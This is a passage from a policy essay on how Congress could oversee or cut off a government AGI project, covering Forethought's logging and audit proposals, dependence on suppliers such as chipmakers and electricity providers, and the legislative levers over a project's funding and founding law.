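Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes smaller proposals. The government would log its use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee, and GAO would get more capacity to audit AI in national security. Forethought hopes to attach these rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. That route may be slow. By November 2026 the Senate had not voted on its defence policy bill,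 and one analyst expected it to slip into 2027. Logging seems the most useful of these ideas, since it would expose the missing 2%.

### Dependence on people and suppliers

Other writers doubt that AI would make rulers independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not prove a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one must explain why the means of correcting it would fail. Forethought's explanation is that the people who would do the correcting lose their jobs. But some of those people work for suppliers, so a leader cannot dismiss them.

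Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that the government would have been badly placed to respond even if Claude had been a real security risk. Agencies use products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that have Claude built in. A state project would own its models, so it would avoid this dependence. It would still need chips from a few manufacturers, a lot of electricity, and people to build and repair its data centres until robots can do it. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) says shortages of classified compute already delay or end government AI projects.

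A legislature can reach these needs at very different speeds.

| What the project needs | What a legislature could do | When it would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to defence and intelligence agencies | Cut their budgets or forbid the purchases | With the next spending bill |
| Chips | Ban or limit purchases by law | Over several years, as installed chips age |
| Electricity | Limit supply by law; state regulators can delay new connections | Quickly, if the supplier complies |
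| Land and permits | Refuse federal land; local bodies can refuse permits on private land | Only before construction |
| The founding law | Amend it, repeal it or let it expire | When the change takes effect, or on the expiry date |

In Section 889 of the 2019 defence policy act, Congress restricted what the government could buy from certain Chinese companies, and Goodwin and Salem suggest similar rules for military AI. But if Congress banned new chip purchases, the authority would still have its existing chips, which might stay useful for about five years.

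Cutting off the electricity would stop the project fastest, but the legislature does not control the power supply. If the data centre bought its power from TVA, directors chosen by the president would decide whether to obey an order to cut it off, and a court might have to settle the dispute while the models kept running.

An AGI project's independence from Congress would depend on the law that founded it. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Can Delete DOGE* argues that Congress could remove DOGE's budget because no statute had authorised its parent agency. An AGI project set up by presidential order would have the same weakness, and could not lawfully keep its sales income. A project with a statutory charter would be much safer from Congress, since the president could veto a repeal. Forethought suggests including an expiry date in any template for a government project. The project's supporters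 would then have to pass a new law to keep it going, however much money it had.
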